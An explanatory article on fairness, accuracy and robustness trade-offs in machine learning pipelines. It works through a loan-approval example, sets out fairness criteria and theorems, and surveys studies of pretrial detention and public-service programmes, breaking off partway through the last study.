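# Trade-offs between fairness, accuracy and robustness in machine learning pipelines

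## What are fairness, accuracy and robustness, and what counts as a trade-off?

A machine learning model is a program that finds patterns in records of past cases and applies them to new ones. Banks, courts, hospitals and employers use such models to help decide who gets a loan, who stays in jail before trial, who receives extra care and who gets an interview. Developers have usually judged a model by its accuracy, meaning how well its predictions match what later happens. Fairness concerns how the model's decisions and mistakes affect different people, particularly groups that differ in race, sex or age. Robustness concerns whether the model keeps working when someone tampers with its inputs or when conditions change.

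Improving one of these can worsen another. The best-known dispute began in 2016, when the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a risk score that US judges consult when deciding whether to release defendants before trial. Among defendants in Broward County, Florida, who did not go on to reoffend, Black people were more than twice as likely as white people to be labelled high-risk. In *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) examined how much closing such gaps would reduce public safety, and found that the reduction could be large. Researchers have since studied the same trade-off in lending, health care and taxation, and their findings differ widely.

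### One loan, from start to finish

A pipeline is the sequence of steps from collecting and cleaning data, through training a model and setting thresholds, to deployment. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (Black, Naidu and colleagues, 2023) divides it into seven stages, and a bank that wants to automate its lending goes through all seven.

The bank starts with a viability assessment, asking whether a model would do better than its loan officers and whether it has the data and staff to build one. Problem formulation comes next. The bank wants to lend to creditworthy people, but no record contains creditworthiness, so it picks something measurable to predict, such as the probability that a borrower misses a payment. During data collection it gathers past applications. It has the incomes and debts of everyone who applied, but repayment records only for the people it lent to.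 Data preparation (Black and colleagues call it preprocessing) means filling in or dropping missing values and choosing which facts the model may use. In the modelling stage the bank picks a type of model and trains it, adjusting it until its predictions fit past outcomes. It then tests the model on records it kept out of training. Finally, it deploys the model, which involves setting a threshold for approving applicants, deciding whether staff may overrule the result, and monitoring performance over time.

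The bank can enforce fairness at several points in this pipeline. Pre-processing methods change the training data, in-processing methods change the training procedure, and post-processing methods change the model's outputs, for instance by giving each group its own threshold. Experiments often cover only a small part of the pipeline. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) runs four stages (data preparation, a baseline classifier, a fairness adjustment to the outputs, and monitoring for drift) across eight evaluations, one of them on loans from the lender Lending Club. Such a pipeline starts after someone has chosen what to predict and whom to collect data on. Black and colleagues warn that intervening at the wrong stage can itself produce a trade-off between fairness and accuracy.

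### An example with numbers

Suppose a bank receives 500 applications from group A and 500 from group B. Its model sorts the applicants into four bands, and each band's repayment probability is correct for both groups.

| Probability of repaying | Applicants in A | Applicants in B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 200 | 50 |
| 0.6 | 150 | 100 |
| 0.4 | 100 | 150 |
| 0.2 | 50 | 200 |

Multiplying out each row shows that the bank can expect 300 people in A and 200 in B to repay. The base rate, the share of a group that has the outcome being predicted, is therefore 60% in A and 40% in B.

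The bank approves everyone whose probability of repaying is above 0.5. In A it approves 350 people, of whom 250 repay, and refuses 150, of whom 100 would have defaulted. It is therefore right about 250 + 100 = 350 of the 500 people, or 70%. In B it approves 150 people, of whom 100 repay, and refuses 350, of whom 250 would have defaulted, so it is again right about 70%. The rule is equally accurate for the two groups, but it approves 70% of A and 30% of B.

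### Accuracy

Y = 1 means that an applicant would repay, Ŷ = 1 means that the bank approves the applicant, and G is the applicant's group. Accuracy in the narrow sense is Pr(Ŷ = Y), the share of correct decisions. Researchers also use the word more loosely. *Testing the Fairness-Accuracy Improvability of Algorithms* (Auerbach, Liang and colleagues, 2024) uses it for any objective that does not directly concern inequity between groups.

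One such objective is precision, Pr(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1), the share of approved applicants who repay, which is 71% in A and 67% in B. A bank will probably care more about profit. If a default costs twice what a repaid loan earns, lending pays only when the probability of repayment exceeds two thirds, so the bank should approve only the top band. That rule earns twice as much as the 0.5 rule, although its accuracy is 65% rather than 70%. A study that reports only accuracy may therefore be a poor guide to profit, and vice versa.

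Corbett-Davies and colleagues put the balance of benefit and cost into a formula for utility:

u(d, c) = E[Y·d(X)] − c·E[d(X)]

Here d(X) is the probability of taking the action for someone with characteristics X, and c is the cost of acting, in units of the benefit. In their setting, the action is detention and the benefit is a violent crime prevented. For the bank above, c is two thirds. Without any fairness requirement, the best rule is to act whenever Pr(Y = 1 | X) is at least c. A lender's c can be high. In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) studied US credit scores by imagining a lender who breaks even when 82% of borrowers avoid default, so that a bad loan loses about four and a half times what a good loan earns.

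When a model predicts an amount, its accuracy depends on how close the prediction is to the actual amount. *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (Smith, Harvey and colleagues, 2026) examines the models that US counties use to value homes for property tax. Its main measure is the average gap between the assessed value and the sale price, as a percentage of the sale price.

### Fairness

Group fairness requires some statistic of the decisions to be equal across demographic groups. The simplest version is demographic parity, also called statistical parity, which asks for equal rates of favourable decisions:

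Pr(Ŷ = 1 | G = A) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | G = B)

The bank's rule fails this condition because it approves 70% of applicants in A and 30% in B. Hardt and colleagues object that a lender could satisfy the condition by accepting qualified people in one group and unqualified people in the other, as long as the percentages matched. The bank could also satisfy it by cutting approvals in A to 30% and doing nothing for B. This is an example of levelling down, which achieves equality by making one group worse off and no other group better off.

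Hardt and colleagues proposed two conditions that take the true outcome into account. Equal opportunity asks for equal true positive rates, so that people who would repay have the same chance of a loan in either group:

Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = A) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = B)

In the example, the bank approves 250 of the 300 repayers in A (83%) but only 100 of the 200 in B (50%). Equalized odds also requires equal approval rates among people with Y = 0, which are the false positive rates. The bank approves 50% of the people who would default in A and 17% of those in B, so it meets neither requirement.

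Calibration applies to the score S that the model produces before anyone sets a threshold. It requires a given score to mean the same probability of the outcome in every group:

Pr(Y = 1 | S = s, G = A) = Pr(Y = 1 | S = s, G = B), for every s

The bank's scores pass the calibration test, since 0.6 means a 60% chance of repayment whoever the applicant is. One set of decisions can therefore look fair by calibration and overall accuracy but fail the other three tests. In general, the criteria conflict.

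Individual fairness starts from pairs of people and requires that those who are similar for the task receive similar treatment. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, gave it a precise form:

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

M(x) is the set of probabilities that the classifier gives to each outcome for person x, D is the distance between two such sets, and d is how different the two people are with respect to the task. For a yes-or-no decision, D can be the difference between their chances of approval. If d is the difference in repayment probability, an applicant at 0.6 and an applicant at 0.4 are 0.2 apart, but the bank's rule always approves the first and always refuses the second, so D is 1. A lottery in which each applicant's chance of approval equals their repayment probability would satisfy the condition, but it would get only 60% of decisions right.

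Dwork and colleagues' approach depends on the metric d, and they count finding and justifying it among the hardest parts. They imagine that a regulator or a civil rights organisation might supply the metric.

### Robustness

Adversarial robustness is how well a model keeps its outputs correct when someone slightly alters its inputs to fool it. For a model f, an input x with true answer y, and a limit ε on the size of the alteration δ, the model is robust at x if f(x + δ) = y for every δ no larger than ε. The model's robust accuracy is the share of inputs at which it is robust. For example, an applicant exploits a lack of robustness by slightly raising a stated income until the score crosses the threshold.

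Distribution shift occurs when the joint distribution of characteristics, outcomes and groups in deployment differs from the one in training, and it does not require an adversary. A bank faces such a shift if it trains its model on loans from a boom and then lends in a recession, or if it expands into a new region. Robustness to distribution shift, like robustness to an adversary, may conflict with fairness or accuracy, so "trade-off" can refer to any pair of the three.

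### What counts as a trade-off

People who report a trade-off may be making any of three claims, and these differ greatly in strength.

The weakest trade-off claim is that one intervention lowered accuracy. Applying a fairness method to an unconstrained model (one trained for predictive performance alone) made it get more decisions wrong. This finding is specific to that method, dataset and starting model. Another method might have reached the same level of fairness with a smaller loss of accuracy.

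A stronger claim is that no available model is better on both counts. This is a claim about the Pareto frontier, the set of models for which no available model is better on one objective without being worse on the other. On a chart with accuracy on the vertical axis, fairness on the horizontal axis and a dot for every model the bank could build, the frontier is the upper right edge of the cloud of dots. If the bank's model is on that edge, the bank can gain fairness only by giving up accuracy, or the reverse. If its model is below the edge, it can improve both at once. If a single model beats all the others on both axes, the frontier contains only that model and there is no trade-off.

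The loan example shows how a bank can end up below the edge. Suppose it has good records on A but none that distinguish applicants in B from one another. It can do no better than assign everyone in B the base rate of 0.4 and refuse all 500. It is then right about 60% of B and 65% of applicants overall, and it approves 70% of A and nobody in B. If it obtains the records that sort B into the four bands, overall accuracy rises to 70%, the gap in approval rates falls from 70 points to 40, and the gap in true positive rates falls from 83 points to 33, with no loss to the bank except the price of the records.

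Auerbach and colleagues call an algorithm dominated if another algorithm in a permitted class is more accurate for each of two groups and has a smaller disparity between them. To test for this, they use half of the data to search for a better algorithm and the other half to check that its gains are not due to chance, and they repeat this over many random splits. They applied the test to a commercial algorithm that a large hospital used to select patients for a care programme, and found that simple linear models dominated it.

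Smith and colleagues found joint gains on a much larger scale. They define fairness in property tax as the absence of regressivity, where owners of cheaper homes pay tax on a larger share of their home's value. When they added more facts about each property to a valuation model that used only three property characteristics, accuracy and fairness both changed significantly in 908 of 2,059 counties, and both improved in 907 of those. A model that sparse had plenty of room to improve. A harder comparison added census data about neighbourhoods to the counties' existing assessments. In that comparison, 238 of 1,619 counties changed significantly, and 229 of those improved on both measures. This is good evidence that current assessments lie well below the frontier in those counties. It does not show that the frontier is a single point, and Smith and colleagues accept that trade-offs might appear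 once assessments get much better.

The strongest claim of a trade-off is that no possible model could do better on both measures. This is a claim about the population, so it can't be established just by trying out models. Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney (2025), in *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, point out that computing the true frontier exactly would take unlimited data. A model built from a finite sample falls short of its target point on the frontier, and the shortfall can raise one group's errors while lowering the other's. *FACT* (2020) distinguishes between a frontier for all classifiers, measured against the best predictor the data could support, and a frontier for classifiers derived from one already trained. The second gives more realistic bounds.

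Even a proof of impossibility holds only for certain information. Liang, Lu and Mu (2021), in *Algorithm Design*, define their frontier for a given set of inputs. If the bank knows only the four bands, no rule can be right more than 70% of the time, but that limit may rise if the bank also learns who has always paid the rent on time. Much of the literature does not make these distinctions. Cooper and Abrams (2021), in *Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research*, criticise work that assumes fairness and accuracy are opposed without examining that assumption.

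### The benchmark datasets

Experiments on trade-offs repeatedly use the same few public datasets. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) surveyed fairness papers from 2014 to mid-2021 and counted 118 uses of Adult, 81 of COMPAS and 35 of German Credit. It advised scepticism towards broad real-world claims based on these datasets.

- Adult contains 48,842 people from a 1994 US census survey, and the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021), in *Retiring Adult*, showed that only about one in nine women earned that much, and that with a cut-off near $25,000 the accuracy lost by enforcing demographic parity is significantly larger.
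- COMPAS is ProPublica's file on defendants in Broward County, and the task is to predict reoffending within two years, though the labels record new arrests. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) traced its artificially high reoffending rate to a data-processing mistake.
- German Credit covers borrowers at a bank in southern Germany from 1973 to 1975, and the task is to predict punctual repayment. One code covers both single men and women who were married, divorced or separated, so nobody can recover the borrowers' sex, although many papers have compared men and women with it.
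- folktables is the replacement for Adult that Ding and colleagues built from a newer and much larger census survey. It offers tasks on income, employment, health insurance, moving house and commuting, for every US state and each year from 2014 to 2018, so researchers can also use it to study distribution shift.

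## When must a fairer model be less accurate?

A fairness requirement does not reduce accuracy if the most accurate rule already satisfies it. If that rule fails the requirement and no other rule is as accurate, meeting the requirement must reduce accuracy. The size of the loss depends on the fairness measure and on how risk varies within each group. The main theorems assume that the decision-maker knows each person's true chance of the outcome.

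### One threshold or two

Corbett-Davies and colleagues derive the best rule from their utility formula, which sets the benefit of acting against its cost c. The decision-maker cannot see the outcome Y in advance, but may know the risk p(X) = Pr(Y = 1 | X), the chance of the outcome for someone with characteristics X. Putting p(X) in place of Y leaves the average unchanged:

u(d, c) = E[d(X)·(p(X) − c)]

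Each person the decision-maker acts on contributes p(X) − c, and everyone else contributes nothing. The best rule therefore acts on everyone whose risk p(X) is above c and on nobody whose risk is below it. Once p(X) is known, the person's group does not affect the decision, so the same threshold applies to everyone.

Accuracy works the same way with c = 0.5. Approving an applicant is correct with probability p, and refusing is correct with probability 1 − p. Approving rather than refusing therefore adds 2p − 1 expected correct decisions, which is positive only when p is above 0.5. So no rule based on the four bands can beat the bank's 70% accuracy in the loan example.

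If the bank must approve the same share of each group, it does best by approving the applicants in each group who are most likely to repay, whatever the share is. This sets a threshold for each group, but the thresholds generally differ. If the share is 40%, everyone approved in A has a 0.8 chance of repaying, while some of those approved in B have a 0.4 chance.

Under equal opportunity, the best rule also uses a threshold in each group. Suppose the bank approves two people who each have a 0.4 probability of repaying, but refuses someone in the same group with a probability of 0.8. The two approvals yield 0.8 expected repayers and 1.2 expected defaulters. Approving the third person instead yields the same 0.8 expected repayers but only 0.2 expected defaulters. The swap leaves the group's true positive rate unchanged and reduces expected bad loans by one, so the best rule leaves no such swaps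 to make.

Corbett-Davies and colleagues use a similar swap to prove the result for equal false positive rates, and show that it still holds if the law allows a small gap between groups. Their proof assumes that risk varies continuously. When many people share the same risk, as in the loan example, the bank may have to approve only some of the people in a band, chosen by lottery.

Later work extends the result. *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (2026) characterises the best fair rule when there are more than two possible outcomes. *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2026) expresses both groups' thresholds in terms of a single number and picks the smallest adjustment that brings the gap in approval rates within the permitted limit.

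Menon and Williamson (2017) showed in *The cost of fairness in classification* that if a bank may not look at an applicant's group, the rule with the best trade-off between accuracy and fairness uses a threshold that varies from person to person. The threshold depends on how strongly the rest of the applicant's record points to one group or the other. They also showed that the accuracy lost to fairness depends on how much predicting the outcome overlaps with predicting the group. If an applicant's record carries no information about the group, any rule based on it satisfies demographic parity with no loss of accuracy. The loss is large when the facts that predict repayment also predict group membership.

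### What parity costs the bank

The bank's 0.5 rule approves 350 of the 500 applicants in A and 150 of the 500 in B. To reach demographic parity, the bank has to close this gap of 200 people. Changing decisions for the applicants nearest the threshold loses the least accuracy. Refusing someone in A with a 0.6 chance of repaying means being right 40% of the time instead of 60%, a loss of 0.2 expected correct decisions. Approving someone in B with a 0.4 chance also loses 0.2. So 200 changes lose an expected 40 correct decisions out of 1,000, and accuracy falls from 70% to 66%.

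To satisfy equal opportunity, the bank must close a gap of 33.3 percentage points in true positive rates (83.3% in A, 50% in B). Refusing one person in A who has a 0.6 chance of repaying reduces the expected number of approved repayers by 0.6 out of 300, which lowers A's rate by 0.2 points. Approving one person in B who has a 0.4 chance adds 0.4 out of 200, which raises B's rate by 0.2 points. Either change reduces the expected number of correct decisions by 0.2, so closing the gap by one point means one fewer correct decision. Closing the whole gap means 33.3 fewer, which lowers accuracy to about 66.7%.

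The bank can mix refusals in A and approvals in B in different proportions without changing accuracy. The table shows the two ends of the range for each requirement, with expected numbers rounded to whole people.

| Rule | Approved in A | Approved in B | Repayers approved in A (of 300) | Repayers approved in B (of 200) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold at 0.5 | 350 | 150 | 250 | 100 | 70% |
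| Demographic parity, 40% approved | 200 | 200 | 160 | 120 | 66% |
| Demographic parity, 60% approved | 300 | 300 | 220 | 160 | 66% |
| Equal opportunity, 53% of repayers approved | 200 | 167 | 160 | 107 | 66.7% |
| Equal opportunity, 80% of repayers approved | 333 | 300 | 240 | 160 | 66.7% |

*Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (Sharma, Koç and colleagues, 2026) gives explicit formulas for the thresholds that minimise the error rate plus λ times the gap between groups. A larger λ puts more weight on reducing the gap. For demographic parity, the threshold is 0.5 + λ/(2π) in the group with more approvals and 0.5 − λ/(2π) in the other, where π is the group's share of the population. Each group makes up half of the bank's applicants, so λ = 0.1 gives thresholds of 0.6 in A and 0.4 in B. The formula for equal opportunity gives the same two thresholds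 at the same λ. Removing each point of the gap therefore lowers accuracy by 0.1 points, which matches the totals above: removing 40 points lowers accuracy by 4 points, and removing 33.3 lowers it by 3.3.

The formula has two consequences beyond this example. If risk varies continuously, some applicants sit almost exactly at 0.5, and reversing their decisions loses almost no accuracy. The first reductions in a gap therefore lose little accuracy, but further reductions lose more as the gap closes. The formula also divides by π, so the smaller group's threshold moves further. If B made up a tenth of applicants, its threshold would move nine times as far as A's, because each decision in a small group has a larger effect on that group's rate.

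Demographic parity can reduce the bank's profit far more than its accuracy. If a default again costs twice what a repaid loan earns, approving only the top band yields a profit equal to the earnings from 100 repaid loans. Under parity, the most profitable choice is to approve 150 people in each group, which yields the equivalent of 60 repaid loans. Profit falls by 40%, while accuracy falls only from 65% to 64%.

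The parity rule that approves 60% of each group may also harm borrowers. It lends to 150 people in B who each have a 0.4 chance of repaying, so 90 of them are expected to default. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, use this kind of misclassification to argue that parity can harm the groups it is meant to protect. They prefer a single threshold on the best available risk estimates, and regard holding everyone to the same standard as a form of fairness in itself. On that view, the theorem describes a conflict between two ideas of fairness as well as between fairness and accuracy. The argument about harm is weaker where a favourable decision carries little risk for the person who receives it, as with a job interview.

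### A limit that holds for every model

The thresholds above depend on the details of each group's risks. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved a limit that needs only the base rates. Let r_A and r_B be the base rates, e_A and e_B the error rates, and q the approval rate that the groups share under demographic parity. Then:

1. e_A ≥ |r_A − q| and e_B ≥ |r_B − q|
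2. e_A + e_B ≥ |r_A − q| + |q − r_B|
3. e_A + e_B ≥ |r_A − r_B|

The first line holds because the bank must make mistakes if the number of people it approves differs from the number who would repay. If 60% of a group would repay and the bank approves 50%, it must be wrong about at least 10% of the group. The second line adds the two inequalities, and the third follows because the distance from r_A to r_B through q is at least the direct distance between them.

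It follows that at least one group has an error rate of at least half the difference in base rates, whatever the training method. Zhao and Gordon studied neural networks trained to summarise people's records in a form that conceals their group, and the limit applies to those networks just as it does to a simple formula.

In the loan example, the limit is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. If the bank approves half of each group, its error rate is 34% in both, so the sum is 0.68. This is far above the limit because most of the bank's errors aren't caused by requiring parity. Even under the unconstrained rule, the error rates sum to 0.6, since nobody can tell which of the applicants at 0.6 will repay.

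Without a fairness requirement, a bank that can foresee every outcome approves 300 people in A and 200 in B and makes no mistakes. If it has to approve 250 in each, it turns away 50 repayers in A and lends to 50 defaulters in B. Its error rate is then 0.1 in each group, and the sum of 0.2 exactly meets the limit. With perfect foresight, demographic parity lowers accuracy by 10 points instead of 4, even though the fair rule's accuracy rises from 66% to 90%. Better prediction does not remove this kind of trade-off when base rates differ.

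The bound adds the groups' error rates without weighting them by group size, so overall accuracy can stay high even when all the errors fall on a minority. If 95% of applicants came from A, the bank with perfect foresight could approve 60% of each group and still be right 99% of the time, but all its mistakes would be in B.

Parity can reduce accuracy even when the bound is zero. Take two groups of equal size, each with a base rate of 60%. Everyone in the first group has a 0.6 chance of repaying, while in the second, half have a 0.9 chance and half have a 0.3 chance. A threshold of 0.5 approves all of the first group and half of the second, and is right 70% of the time. The best rule with equal approval rates approves half of each group and is right 65% of the time. Corbett-Davies and colleagues make the same point with two simulated populations that have the same average risk but different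 spreads. Corbett-Davies and Goel call the problem infra-marginality. Approval and error rates reflect everyone on one side of the threshold, so they can differ between groups even when the threshold is the same.

### Equalized odds and levelling down

A bank with perfect foresight satisfies equalized odds. It approves everyone who would repay and nobody who would default, so both groups have a true positive rate of 100% and a false positive rate of zero. Hardt and colleagues designed the criterion with this property in mind. It compares the groups' approval rates separately among repayers and among defaulters, so the bank can satisfy it even when the groups repay at different rates.

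*Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (Zhao, Coston and colleagues, 2019) showed that the lower limit on error drops to zero if a network's summaries of people look alike across groups among those with the same outcome. It also proved that any classifier built on such summaries has a gap in approval rates no larger than the gap in base rates. However, a lower limit of zero does not guarantee accuracy. The paper's method did better than its rivals on balanced data, but on an imbalanced dataset it equalized error rates only by losing accuracy.

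Real predictions are imperfect, and they are often less accurate for one group than for another. Suppose that groups A and B are the same size and that half the people in each would repay a loan. The bank's records on A are good enough to divide the group into one half with a 0.9 chance of repaying and another with a 0.1 chance. Its records on B are poorer, so the two halves have chances of 0.7 and 0.3. If the bank lends to everyone whose chance is above 0.5, it makes the correct decision for about 90% of A and 70% of B, or 80% overall. The true positive rate is 90% for A and 70% for B, and the false positive rate is 10% for A and 30% for B.

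The bank cannot raise its accuracy on B above 70% without better records. To make both error rates equal with the least loss of accuracy, it has to make its decisions on A worse, which is known as levelling down. It would refuse a quarter of A's strong applicants at random and approve a quarter of A's weak ones, bringing A's approval rates to 70% for strong applicants and 30% for weak ones. Overall accuracy falls to 70%, and nobody in B benefits.

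Equal opportunity does less damage, but a bank that maximises accuracy would still level down. The most accurate rule that satisfies it leaves decisions about B unchanged and refuses more than a fifth of A's strong applicants, for an overall accuracy of 75.6%. The bank could instead raise B's true positive rate to 90% by lending to two thirds of B's weak applicants, but accuracy would then be only 73.3%.

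Hardt and colleagues prove that, for each false positive rate, the best true positive rate available under equalized odds is the lowest of the rates that the groups could reach separately. The worst-predicted group therefore limits accuracy for everyone. Hardt and colleagues see an advantage in this, because a bank that loses money through poor predictions about one group has a reason to collect better data on that group. This incentive helps only if better data exist and the bank can afford them. Until then, people in the better-predicted groups lose out without any benefit to the worst-predicted group.

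Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, trace the problem to how developers choose among rules that meet the same requirement. A bank satisfies demographic parity if it approves everyone, no one or any share in between, as long as the share is the same in each group. Developers usually pick the most accurate option, which means changing the decisions the model is least confident about, in both groups, because these changes reduce accuracy the least.

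The two equal opportunity rules in the table both have an accuracy of 66.7%, but they affect repayers very differently. Compared with the original rule, one approves 90 fewer repayers in A and only 7 more in B, while the other approves 10 fewer in A and 60 more in B. A developer who looks only at accuracy and the size of the gap cannot distinguish between the two rules.

Mittelstadt and colleagues imagine a screening system that misses more cancers among Black patients than among white patients. A hospital can flag more Black patients for follow-up, though this will cause some false alarms. If a gap remains after the hospital has done all it can, it could close the gap by no longer flagging some white patients. That would leave more cancers undetected without helping any Black patient.

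They propose minimum rate constraints instead, which set a floor for every group without requiring equality. If the bank in the table had to approve at least 80% of repayers in each group, it could leave A's rate at 83% and raise B's to 80%. Its accuracy would be 67%, slightly higher than under exact equality. B's rate would be the same as under equality, and A's would not fall. However, a small gap between the groups would remain, and someone would have to justify the floor.

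Levelling down also happens on real data. Mittelstadt and colleagues ran a standard example from Fairlearn, a widely used fairness toolkit, on the Adult dataset and found that it closed gaps by raising the disadvantaged group's rate and lowering the advantaged group's. This effect is milder than in the screening example because one group gained. They also cite computer vision work by Zietlow and colleagues, who found that most fairness methods narrowed the gap in true positive rates while lowering the average rate for every group.

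### The cost of treating similar people similarly

Dwork and colleagues define individual fairness as a limit on how differently a model can treat two people: their chances of approval may differ by no more than the distance between them, a measure of how different they are. Any threshold that approves one of two similar people and rejects the other therefore conflicts with individual fairness.

Take two applicants with repayment chances of 0.45 and 0.55, and suppose that their distance is 0.1. Let a be the first applicant's chance of approval and b the second's. The bank's expected accuracy over the two is

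½[0.45a + 0.55(1 − a) + 0.55b + 0.45(1 − b)] = 0.5 + 0.05(b − a)

Without a fairness requirement, the bank refuses the first and approves the second, so b − a = 1 and accuracy is 55%. Under the requirement, b − a can be at most 0.1, so accuracy falls to 50.5% and the bank loses nine tenths of its advantage over a coin toss. Accuracy depends only on b − a, so approval chances of 0 and 0.1 are exactly as accurate as 0.9 and 1, and individual fairness allows either pair.

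In the full loan example, this condition reduces accuracy more than either group requirement does. If the distance between two applicants is the difference in their repayment chances, no rule that satisfies the condition can be more accurate than the lottery described earlier, which is right 60% of the time. Dwork and colleagues show that finding the best rule is in general a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that computers can solve efficiently.

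Whoever sets the distances between bands decides how much accuracy the bank gives up. If a regulator doubled every distance, up to a maximum of 1, the best acceptable rule would be right 67% of the time. If it set the distance between any two different bands to 1, the threshold rule would be acceptable and the bank would give up no accuracy.

For this reason, Dwork and colleagues would have an outside body, not the company, set the distances, and would keep them public and open to revision. They accept that the distances will probably be only society's best current approximation to the truth. They also allow for deliberate adjustments, as some college admissions offices make when they add points to disadvantaged students' test scores. A regulator that thinks poverty has hidden some applicants' ability could shorten the distance between those applicants and richer ones with better records.

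Even a regulator with settled views could not write down the distance between every pair of people. *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) points out that no method using only a sample can guarantee the condition for everyone. Any practical guarantee must therefore be weaker than the original definition.

Some evidence suggests that the conflict is less severe for many individuals. In *On the Correlation between Individual Fairness and Predictive Accuracy in Probabilistic Models*, Antonucci, Rossetto and Duvnjak (2025) measured how much a prediction changes when only a person's sensitive characteristics, such as race or sex, are altered. Across fourteen datasets, the predictions that changed least tended to be more accurate. In eight of the datasets, the trained models never used the sensitive characteristics, so being fair by this measure did not reduce their accuracy.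 However, this test is much easier to pass than Dwork and colleagues' condition, because a model can pass it while relying on a postcode that reveals race, or while making opposite predictions for two nearly identical applicants.

### What the theorems assume

The theorems assume that Y is the true outcome. If recorded outcomes are wrong more often for one group, a rule can match the records less accurately while predicting the true outcomes more accurately. Corbett-Davies and Goel give the example of minor drug offences, for which police arrest Black and white offenders at different rates.

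They also assume that the decision-maker knows each person's risk exactly. A real model only estimates it, and its errors may affect one group more than another. Hardt and colleagues bound the extra loss from an imperfect score under equalized odds. They compare the shares of people above each possible threshold under the imperfect and ideal scores, separately for repayers and defaulters in each group. If these shares never differ by more than 0.01, the best fair rule based on the imperfect score has an expected loss at most about 0.028 higher than the best fair rule based on the ideal one. Finite samples add further error.

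The set of facts about each person is also fixed. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a bank that judges minority applicants by neighbourhood alone and ignores their incomes and credit histories. Its scores can be perfectly calibrated, and a single threshold would be the best way to use them, but the bank would still turn away creditworthy people whom a fuller record would identify. Leaving out a sensitive characteristic can also do harm. Women are less likely to reoffend violently than men with similar criminal histories, so a risk score that ignores sex overstates women's risk.

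Finally, utility is fixed and includes only the immediate costs and benefits of each decision. Corbett-Davies and colleagues treat every violent crime as equally harmful and every detention as equally costly. Corbett-Davies and Goel note that different lending standards for different groups might improve the distribution of wealth in the long run, and that a diverse student body may benefit all students. If a university counts diversity among its aims, separate thresholds may be its best policy even without a fairness requirement. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022) examines college admissions where people disagree about such aims. If their preferences are consistent in a certain technical sense, every policy on the Pareto frontier sets a threshold for each group, and the remaining disagreement is about where to set the thresholds.

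## How much accuracy has been lost on real decisions?

In studies of real data, the accuracy lost to fairness has ranged from almost nothing to nearly half of a model's precision. Sometimes there is no loss, as when Smith and colleagues improved both the accuracy and the fairness of property tax assessments. The estimates differ partly because the decisions differ, and partly because researchers tested different methods and measured the loss in different units.

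### Detention before trial

Corbett-Davies and colleagues estimated the loss for the Broward County defendants in ProPublica's dataset. They kept 3,377 Black and white defendants who were either arrested for a violent crime within two years or spent two years at liberty without such an arrest. They trained their own model to predict these arrests because COMPAS scores are coarse and were not tuned to the county. The model did not use race, and adding race did not improve its predictions.

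Every rule in the comparison detains 30% of defendants, the share that COMPAS rates as medium or high risk. The safest rule detains the 30% with the highest predicted risk. It would detain 40% of Black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Among people with no later arrest for a violent crime, it would detain 32% of Black defendants and 14% of white defendants.

The researchers then looked for the safest rule under each of three fairness requirements: demographic parity, equal false positive rates, and equal detention rates among defendants with a similar number of prior convictions (none, one or two, three or four, five or more). They set the thresholds on 70% of the data, measured the results on the other 30%, and averaged over 100 random splits.

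| Requirement | Estimated rise in violent crime by released defendants | Share of detainees who are low risk |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | 9% | 17% |
| Equal false positive rates | 7% | 14% |
| Equal detention rates at similar numbers of prior convictions | 4% | 10% |

A low-risk detainee here is someone the safest rule would have released. The number of detainees is fixed, so for each low-risk person detained, a riskier defendant goes free. Out of 1,000 defendants, demographic parity would detain about 51 low-risk people and release about 51 riskier ones.

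These are estimates from past records, and no court changed its decisions to produce them. The loss also sounds more serious as a rise in violent crime than as a fall in accuracy. Suppose that 70 of the 700 people released under the safest rule (10%) would commit a violent crime. A 9% rise then means about 6 more crimes, and about 6 more of the 300 detainees would have committed no violent crime if released. The court would be wrong about 12 or 13 more people in 1,000, so accuracy would fall by about 1.3 percentage points.

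### Choosing whom to help

The best-known evidence for a tiny loss comes from programmes that offer help. Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, studied three projects they had carried out with governments. Johnson County, Kansas, wanted to offer mental health support to people at risk of returning to jail. San Jose, California, wanted to inspect the most dangerous apartment buildings first, and El Salvador wanted to support students likely to drop out. They also used public data to study a fourth, hypothetical programme, which would help teachers whose appeals on the crowdfunding site DonorsChoose were likely to fail.

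Each programme can handle a fixed number of cases, k, and selects the k cases with the highest predicted risk. Rodolfa and colleagues measured accuracy as precision, the share of selected cases that really had the problem. They measured fairness as the ratio between two groups' true positive rates (which they call recall), so a ratio of 1 means equal opportunity.

| Programme | Places on the list | Base rate | Groups compared by | Later cohorts tested | p-value for the change in precision |
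|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health outreach | 500 | 12% | Race | 10 | 0.84 |
| Housing inspections | 500 | 43% | Neighbourhood income | 9 | 0.47 |
| Student support | 10,000 | 25% | Age relative to school grade | 5 | 0.71 |
| School crowdfunding | 1,000 | 24% | School poverty | 10 | 0.83 |

To adjust a model, the researchers used a past cohort to work out how many of the k places each group needed for the true positive rates to match. They then retrained the model, gave each group that number of places in the next cohort, and filled them with the group's highest-risk cases. Testing on a later cohort is a harder test than using a random split of one dataset, because policies and populations change between cohorts.

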